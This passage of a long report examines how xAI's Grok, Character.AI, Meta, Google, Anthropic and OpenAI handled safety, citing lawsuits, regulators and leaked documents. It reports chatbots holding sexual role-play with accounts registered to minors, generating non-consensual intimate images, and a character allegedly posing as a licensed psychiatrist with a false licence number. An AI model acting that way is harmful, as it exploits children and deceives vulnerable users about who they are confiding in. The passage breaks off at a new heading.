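Grok's images interfered with people's privacy by using their likenesses for purposes they had not agreed to, and attacked their dignity. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the later ban through the European Parliament, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that such tools serve to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, "overwhelmingly women". The images are therefore also a matter of equality. AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in its sample, about a third of them politicians, so women may also have to consider the risk of this abuse before standing for office.

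Children have a right to protection from sexual exploitation. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports a girl's claim that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photo of her at age 11. The suit alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive. If proven, this would show that weak safeguards attracted an abuser who might have found other tools harder to use.

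### The push for usage and Musk's dislike of moderation

Former staff describe a strong push for users. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk spent long hours at xAI and promoted "user active seconds", a new measure of how long people converse with Grok. Siddiqui and colleagues cite two people for this. They also describe Grok's rank among Apple's free apps, dozens of places below ChatGPT, as a sore spot for Musk.

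Documents support the staff's account. The Washington Post obtained a waiver asking employees to accept work with sexual and disturbing material. It also verified source code containing instructions for Grok's companion characters. One instruction told the flirtatious character Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive of the user, and another asked for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". The documents are third-grade evidence that xAI used sexual and emotional content to hold people's attention. But they concern invented characters and record no decision to let users undress real people.

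xAI also changed how it trained Grok. It had told several teams to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to make it, but by the summer of 2025 one worker heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* summarises Business Insider's interviews with more than 30 current and former employees. Twelve described seeing large amounts of explicit content in their work, including users' requests for child abuse images.

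Musk's beliefs also explain much of this. He has long campaigned against "woke" AI and what he calls censorship, and one of Gold's sources said he had been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok "for a long time". According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. The same report describes staff frustrated that Grok had failed to catch up with its rivals.

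OpenAI, Google and Meta competed in the same market as xAI, and the biggest AI companies typically kept strict limits on sexual images, so competition alone cannot explain what xAI did. The fact that xAI trailed them might explain it, but an owner who dislikes moderation and can overrule his staff would produce the same behaviour. If he was acting on conviction, he would have wanted fewer restrictions even if Grok had led the market.

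One of Musk's arguments combines the two motives. In August 2025 he posted that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed. The head of the company was publicly claiming that sexual content helps a product win, which comes close to fourth-grade evidence. But he was defending explicit content in general and did not say that xAI had dropped protections for real people to beat a rival. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he told the court in the OpenAI trial that a company seeking profit could not be safe, and later acknowledged that xAI seeks a profit too.

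Downloads of Grok rose during the scandal. Daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than on the same days in December, and Musk boasted of the app's place in the rankings. According to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*, French prosecutors said someone may have deliberately generated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February and was planning to sell shares to the public in June. The prosecutors have not published evidence that the controversy was deliberate, so for now the link to investors rests on timing. A simpler explanation is that Musk did not plan the attention but welcomed it.

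### Regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue under the Online Safety Act. X must keep illegal images from British users, remove them quickly, take privacy law into account and protect children. It must also update its risk assessment before any significant change to the service, which makes part of human rights due diligence compulsory. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

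Ofcom's investigation was still open in mid-October, when the regulator narrowed it to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator had found a fault in X's age checks for pornography, which X corrected, and that it is making no finding for now on the duties to protect children. British law did not let Ofcom investigate images made in the separate Grok app. Even so, Ofcom reported in its October update that the company, now called SpaceXAI, had blocked pornographic images in the app for people in Britain and stopped Ani from having explicit conversations with them. Regulatory pressure therefore changed the product before any verdict, but only for users in Britain.

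In late January the European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the investigation remained unresolved and that the American government was pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly. French prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews in April, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Musk welcomed a report that American justice officials had refused to help. By May the prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation of Musk and X that also covers disinformation, according to Davies (2026).

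India's technology ministry ordered X to review Grok's technology, procedures and governance, and Malaysia's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. The US federal Take It Down Act already bans sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The law applies after an image is published, when others may have copied it.

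American victims are also suing xAI. Besides the case that includes the 11-year-old's photo, a survivor of child abuse alleges that Grok used decades-old images of her to make new ones. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Using Child Survivor Photos* reports that she seeks damages under a law that lets victims recover at least $150,000 for each violation. She says in her complaint that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta largely block requests for sexual images, and that xAI marketed a "spicy mode". No court has yet decided whether xAI is liable.

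### The European ban on "nudification"

On 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act began to prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems built for this purpose and also those that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent them from making such material. The second rule matters more for Grok because it is a general-purpose chatbot, and the rule's effect will depend on what counts as reasonable. The Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

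The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum company fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go directly to court. If the authorities enforce it, a careful developer no longer has to fear losing European customers to a rival that allows such pictures, because the ban applies to every company that sells in the EU.

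The EU's ban on AI nudification is far from fully enforced. On its first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. Her doubt is reasonable for Grok inside X, but the Act's risk assessments apply to very large platforms, so a small nudification website would escape them.

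### OpenAI's Sora 2

OpenAI had faced a milder version of the problem a few months earlier. Its Sora 2 app, released on 30 September 2025, made realistic videos with sound. From the start, the app required living people's consent before users could put them in a video. The rule did not cover the dead, and users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October OpenAI blocked depictions of King at his estate's request and promised actors stronger protection for their faces and voices.

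In November, the American consumer group Public Citizen called on OpenAI to withdraw its Sora app, accusing the company of rushing it to market without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI kept it available. Gold mentions that researchers also found Sora videos of people who appeared to be minors in sexualised clothing or positions, and that OpenAI replied that it strictly prohibits such use. Like xAI, OpenAI corrected some faults only after victims or their families had complained, but Sora had started with a protection that Grok's picture editor lacked. Competition then held Sora back, because it was among the projects that Altman paused during his "code red" that December.

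## Companion chatbots and children at Character.AI and Meta

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend, lover or therapist, for as long as the user wants to talk. The person most at risk is the user, whereas Grok's image tools mostly harmed people who had never used them. Character.AI, a start-up, sold little besides these chatbots. Meta added them to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which together have about three billion users. Both companies allowed users aged 13 and over. Character.AI depended on outside investors and Meta did not, so comparing them helps to separate investor pressure from competitive pressure.

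### What children's rights standards ask for before a launch

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. It protects their privacy and their freedom to seek information, gives them a say in matters that affect them, and obliges states to protect them from sexual and other exploitation. The treaty binds states, not companies, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. However, the UN Guiding Principles give every business, including American companies, a responsibility to respect children's rights.

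In 2021 the committee that monitors the Convention issued General Comment No. 25, which explains how the Convention applies online. The committee told governments to require companies to carry out child rights due diligence, in particular child rights impact assessments that the public can read. UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, published policy guidance on AI for children the same year. UNICEF asks developers to test their systems for safety and to assess the effects on children throughout a system's life.

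For a companion chatbot, the assessment would start with whether children are likely to use it, whatever the terms of service allow. The company would then examine how the characters respond to sexual talk or to a child who mentions suicide, whether a child could come to depend on them, and who can read the conversations. It would consult children, parents and specialists before deciding which features to leave out and for which ages. A limited version might serve children better than a complete ban, because they also have rights to information and expression.

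The court records and press reports about the two companies contain no mention of such an assessment before launch. In September 2023, US senator Edward Markey asked Meta whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users. In a second letter, Markey (2025) wrote that Meta had ignored the question and concluded that it was either hiding its research or not doing any. Meta may have had legal reasons not to answer, so its silence is weak evidence of what it knew. But under the UN standard, companies are expected to report how they deal with serious risks, and Meta did not do so when asked.

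### Leaving Google to launch faster

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on chatbot technology at Google before they founded Character.AI. Explaining the move in a later interview, Shazeer said that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching "anything fun" and that he wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. Lawyers for a bereaved mother later used these remarks against him, according to The Verge Today's *Character ai google wrongful death lawsuit* (2024).

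The founders opened their service to the public in 2022, before ChatGPT, so fear of OpenAI cannot explain the first release. Shazeer's own words are strong evidence that he valued speed over Google's caution, since he had no reason to misrepresent his view. But he was talking about Google's worry for its brand, and did not mention children or say that he would do without safeguards.

Character.AI became popular with people aged 13 to 25. By 2025 it had 20 million monthly users, and by 2026 its active users spent an average of two hours a day talking to its characters. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put large sums into the company, but it always struggled to earn revenue, according to Futurism's *Billion dollar AI company gives up on AGI*. In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's technology and rehire both founders.

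Character.AI then stopped building its own large models. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* reports that its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that the company had largely given up competing with better-funded developers to build them. Competition therefore pushed the company out of model development and left it with a chat service whose main asset was young people's attention. But Perella was talking about the cost of training models, and nobody at the company has said that competition was a reason for weak protection of minors.

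### Protections that followed the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023 and talked for months with chatbots modelled on *Game of Thrones* characters. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that he died seconds after his last exchange with one of the chatbots. Her complaint accuses Character.AI of making its characters seem human and of offering "psychotherapy without a license", because Setzer had also used bots called "Therapist" and "Are You Feeling Lonely".

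Character.AI added parental controls in December 2024, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* records, two months after Garcia sued and about two years after the launch. In the autumn of 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Between these steps, a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's claims of negligence and product liability. SoftwareSeni's *Character AI lawsuits 2026* quotes the finding that the defendants "plausibly owed a duty of care" because the risks were foreseeable. The judge did not decide whether they had breached that duty. Adam Raine's parents brought a similar case against OpenAI a few months later.

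In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Kentucky sued Character.AI the same day, and *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the case as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. Pennsylvania sued the company in May over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number.

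*Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) reports that staff of New York's attorney general tested Character.AI accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. They counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, about one every four and a half minutes. Some or all of the tests may predate the ban on open-ended chat. Character.AI disputed the attorney general's account and pointed to its age checks, content filters and mental-health resources.

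Character.AI's record looks more like neglect than a decision to endanger children. No published document shows a manager weighing a safeguard for minors and rejecting it, but that may be only because the families settled before a trial could make internal records public. The evidence that investors or rivals caused the neglect is weak at best, since it is only that the company needed money in the years when protections were missing. That need did not stop the company from imposing the ban, which shut out some of its keenest users. Lawsuits more likely prompted the change, though the evidence for that is also mainly timing.

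### A bankruptcy with 21 million users' conversations in it

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and that it blamed legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI talent. Ryan says the decline began when the founders returned to Google. A year before the filing, the company was looking for a sale or new funding at a valuation above $1 billion, according to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology and hired most of its staff.

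The company also put its chat platform up for sale, including the conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to registered minors. Users had told characters posing as therapists and doctors about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The sale also covered the company's risk scores for users it had flagged, according to International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

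Forty-two state attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale, citing the statement in the company's privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) points out that the same policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, including chat transcripts, when selling itself or its assets. A lawyer can reconcile the two clauses by treating the sale of a business as different from the sale of data, but a 14-year-old who read the first clause is unlikely to have expected the second.

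The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid. The contract named no parent company or investors. The attorneys general objected that the contract did not require the buyer to honour existing privacy promises or users' requests to delete their data. North Carolina's Jeff Jackson and others had already asked the court to let users see and delete their information before any sale, as WFAE's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson raises concerns about user data* (2026) reported.

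Tate reports in *Character.ai Promised Not to Sell Your Chats* that the auction, due on 1 December subject to the court's approval, has gone ahead. The attorneys general had asked the court at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any deal. Even that protection would depend on the ages the company has on record, so the chats of a child who had claimed to be an adult could still be sold. Tate advises people not to tell a chatbot anything they would not want a stranger to buy.

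### Who gained and who paid

Character.AI's founders profited from moving quickly and leaving early. They launched a product they thought Google would not, and two years later Google hired them back in a deal worth $2.7 billion that left the start-up to its employees. The deal came after Setzer's death but before his mother sued, so the founders had left before the company faced legal costs from her lawsuit.

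The families suffered most. Employees were left owning a company that went bankrupt two years later, and millions of users lost control over who holds their conversations. Character.AI also fits the judgment-proof problem described on Lawfare much better than the largest developers do. It estimated both its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million, so a large verdict could have taken everything and still left victims unpaid. Google's part in the settlements reduces this problem for the first families, but a later victim would have to claim against a bankrupt company.

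### Meta's chatbot was too well behaved

Meta began with strict limits on sexual talk, which suited a business that sells advertising to all ages. In August 2023, at the hacker conference Defcon, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far less likely than its rivals' to turn sexual or go off script, but it was also more boring. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta loosened the limits to allow explicit content in romantic role-play. Staff warned that this would give underage users access to sexual role-play and adults access to bots posing as children.

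In the autumn of 2024 Zuckerberg asked managers why the bots needed such strict limits and why they could not message users first. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he told them, according to employees who knew of his remarks. If their account is accurate, he objected to safeguards and worried about losing a market in the same conversation. The account rests on employees' memory, which makes it weaker evidence, but it links competition to looser rules more directly than anything published about Character.AI. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

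The Journal's reporters then spent months testing the bots. Until Meta learned of their findings, its main assistant would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta's staff had found the same weakness, and one employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even for a user who said they were 13. Meta called the reporters' method manipulative and the situation "hypothetical", but it created a stricter version of the assistant for teenage accounts. By then it had published a guide for parents that described its generative AI as "available to everyone" and did not mention romantic role-play.

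### Rules that allowed "romantic or sensual" chat

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which run to more than 200 pages. The rules allowed bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Bots could also compliment a child's looks, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

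Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also conceded that Meta had been inconsistent in enforcing its ban on sexual role-play with minors.

An error probably does not fully explain the rules. They distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable ways of talking romantically to children, so somebody had thought about where the limit should be. Reviewers can miss a bad example in 200 pages, though, and the document included a warning that it did not always describe ideal answers. As Markey notes, Meta kept the rules until a reporter found them. Later that month a spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations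 with teens* (2025). As an interim measure, Meta limited teenagers to characters for education and creativity.

TipRanks' *Some inside Meta concerned about AI digital companions, WSJ reports* shows that Jeff Horwitz wrote the Journal's report. He also wrote the Reuters one, so the two are not independent, and some of the same employees may have spoken to him for both. The main evidence for what Meta's leaders decided now comes from a court.

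### What the New Mexico documents show

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over dangers to children on Facebook and Instagram. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the state won access to Meta's chatbot records, which Meta had called "entirely infeasible" to produce in the time left. The resulting emails and messages, which the court made public in January 2026, are third-grade evidence.

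Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) carries Reuters' account of internal Meta messages. In March 2024 one employee wrote that the team had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". Other messages mention romance chatbots that would be open to under-18s. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions would become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

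Some of the documents support Meta. According to a message from February 2024, Zuckerberg thought that the bots should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with bots posing as minors. Stone cited this direction and accused the state of "cherry-picking". The filing contains nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself, only other people's summaries of what he wanted.

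The documents show deliberate choices on some points and neglect on others. Meta's leaders chose to let teenagers have romantic chats and not to give parents a switch, both times overruling staff who had explained the risk. Zuckerberg reportedly did not want the bots to have explicit chats with 13-year-olds, but the Journal's reporters could still have such chats a year later. Adults could also have them with a bot that posed as a schoolgirl. In these cases Meta failed to enforce its own limits, although its testers had reported the failure.

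The documents are weaker evidence of motive. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed" and for a public explanation based on "choice and non-censorship". He may have believed in this principle, as Musk does, or used it to justify a commercial decision. Clegg's email is about reputation, and no published message names a rival. The evidence that competition was a motive is therefore still limited to employees' accounts of the Defcon contest and of the remark about Snapchat and TikTok. None of it mentions investors. Meta loosened its limits without needing to raise money, so a shortage of outside funds cannot explain its decisions.

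### A failed test and a product that Meta held back

At the trial, the state's expert witness Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, presented an internal test from 6 June 2025 in which a chatbot failed in 66.8% of attempts involving child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those involving suicide and self-harm. Meta never released that chatbot (Axios, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found*, 2026), though some reports treated these figures as the failure rates of its public chatbots. Meta said it had halted the launch because of the results, according to *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*.

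This was the right use of a safety test and counts in Meta's favour. McCoy argued that such tests should come before a product reaches the public, especially when minors will use it. AI Studio, which lets people build their own characters, had been open to the public since July 2024, according to Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. Meta removed teenagers' access to companions in January 2026, the month before the trial, and said it would build a new version for them.

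### What the judgment and the settlement cover

In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer law 75,000 times in what it told young people about the risks of its platforms, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. On 6 August the judge added a $567 million fund to repair harm to children's mental health and safety. Only one of the 79 findings of fact in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) concerns chatbots, so hardly any of this money reflects harm that chatbots did.

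For five years, the order requires Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from simulating such interactions with a minor. The judge noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet the company expressed "exasperated surprise" that they misused its chatbots. He considered the misuse predictable. That reasoning also counters Meta's claim that the Journal's tests were hypothetical.

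A ban for under-18s works only if Meta knows who is under 18. The judge refused to order strict age checks, partly because a federal privacy law limits the collection of data from young children. He also reasoned that a burden on Meta alone would drive users to platforms he had no power over, which is the same collective action problem the developers face.

Later that month Meta agreed to a much larger settlement with a coalition of states that had sued over features they said made Facebook and Instagram addictive to children. Press reports give different totals because the settlement ends several lawsuits. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) explains that up to $16.7 billion is for the main case in Oakland and up to $18 billion is for all the cases combined.

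Meta's settlement with states does not appear to cover companion chatbots. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes claims about features of Instagram and Facebook that encourage compulsive use. The terms listed in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) include time limits, a block at night, fewer notifications and an independent auditor, but none mentions chatbots. A ban on misleading statements about safety features might apply to what Meta tells parents about its chatbots. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

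Part of the settlement explicitly addresses competition. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the default daily limit for minors on Meta's apps falls from two hours to one, and Meta pays more. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that success depended on the other platforms following. The states thus accepted that a company will protect children more if its rivals must do the same, but they have no such arrangement for companion chatbots.

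## Weapons and surveillance: Google's dropped pledge and Anthropic's refusal

Courts and regulators pushed Meta, Character.AI and xAI to take more care. In military work, however, the government is the customer, and in 2026 the American government pressed developers to accept fewer limits. Google and Anthropic had each refused to supply AI for certain weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Google dropped its rule in February 2025 without any known threat, and a year later Anthropic kept its rule and lost its business with the Pentagon.

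### The list that Google's employees won

Google's rule came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned in May. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles days later.

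The principles listed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google ruled out weapons and other technologies built or used mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but allowed itself to proceed where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

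The document containing Google's weapons pledge also said the company would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge's wording also fits a system built for drones better than a general chatbot, whose principal purpose is not to serve as a weapon. Even so, Google called its principles "concrete standards", and outsiders could check whether it kept a ban on weapons far more easily than whether it was "socially beneficial".

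### A ban becomes a weighing of benefits and risks

In February 2025 Google announced new AI principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that no longer included its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google said the update was needed because AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and because the G7 countries and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could now follow. It also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Google wanted democracies to lead, and wanted companies and governments that share their values to build AI that "supports national security".

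Google did not mention weapons, surveillance or the old list in the post, so it never explained why it dropped those two bans in particular. It still promised to "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but international law permits many weapons and a good deal of surveillance, so this promise does not replace the bans. Google also said it would assess whether the benefits of each piece of work substantially outweighed the risks. In 2018 that weighing had applied to only one of the four items on the list, and now it applied to everything. Such weighing conflicts with BSR's rule that benefits do not cancel harms.

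Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch both condemned the change, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) recalls.

This looks like evidence of the fourth grade, since the company named competition when it loosened a commitment. But Google was describing a contest between countries, and it presented competition as the background to a general update. That may have been its real reason, or it may have preferred to give a patriotic reason rather than a commercial one. Google competes with Amazon and Microsoft for government cloud and AI contracts, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026), and the old list was an obstacle to some of that business. Politics explains the timing equally well, because the update came in the same month as the Paris summit, when governments were talking mostly about investment. Pressure from investors explains it least well, because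 Google had ample profits.

### Google's classified contract and the staff who objected

Google then rebuilt its military business in steps. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for all its staff that ran on Google's Gemini models, and in March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified work. Classified networks were the next step, and on 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work.

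The employees mainly argued that Google could not enforce any written safeguard on a network with no internet connection. Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l'usage militaire de son IA* (2026) explains that Google cannot see what soldiers ask the model on such a network, what it answers or what they decide based on the answer.

Google signed the same day. According to IBTimes UK, the agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google called the agreement an amendment to an existing contract. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he was "incredibly ashamed".

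In 2018, about 4,000 signatures were enough to end a contract. Clubic calls the 2026 protest much more modest, and a third of its signatories asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisals. Several people left instead. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a Google director's resignation in June. In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces. She told her colleagues that "racing to deploy" AI agents now was a terrible idea, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Google says it oversees its work for governments, and it has kept the contract.

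### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had gone further into military work than its rivals before it objected to anything. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first developer of the most capable models to put them on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The military used Anthropic's model, Claude, for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

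In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Amodei refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon offered new wording, which Anthropic said "made virtually no progress" on either exception (Fortune, 2026). On 26 February Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

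He gave a different reason for each exception. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. The government can already legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. His only stated objection to autonomous weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

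Anthropic's promise is narrower than the one Google made in 2018. Human rights belong to everyone, but Anthropic's first exception protects people in the United States and does not rule out foreign intelligence work. The second exception would lapse if the technology improved enough.

The Pentagon, however, described the limits as broader. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, complained in a television interview that Anthropic's terms also excluded battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Fortune (2026) had reported in February that Anthropic did not allow "lethal" or "kinetic" uses. Either Anthropic's terms were stricter than Amodei's statement suggests, or the company had already dropped some of them during the negotiations.

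The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei says the government had never before applied to an American company. Officials had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the safeguards' removal. Amodei pointed out that the designation treated Claude as a danger to national security, while the threat to use the Act treated it as essential.

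### OpenAI's agreement within hours

Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon took action against Anthropic. Clubic reports that he later admitted the timing had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, which exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company claims the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. That claim depends largely on OpenAI running the system itself. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, the company operates and updates its own filters, and its engineers with security clearance stay involved. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on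 board, which the agreement does not provide.

The contract's wording is looser than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it.

The first version also had no provision on data the government buys, which was Amodei's main example. On 2 March OpenAI announced an extra clause that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The critics mentioned in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* thus had a point when they said the deal left room for surveillance. The new clause still covers only surveillance conducted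 "intentionally".

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | None without human oversight |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | No mass surveillance without human oversight |
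| Control during use | Conditions in the contract | Own filters and staff; may end the contract | No veto over lawful operations |

Outsiders cannot check how any of this works in practice. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that OpenAI's limits would hold. In September it published a document from a public-records lawsuit. The document, described in Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), called for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document was genuine, then withdrew the confirmation, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*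 (2026) notes that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that the document was not marked as a draft. OpenAI's denial may well be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the Pentagon redacted large parts of the later agreement and OpenAI has not published the whole text.

### Two courts and two definitions of a risk

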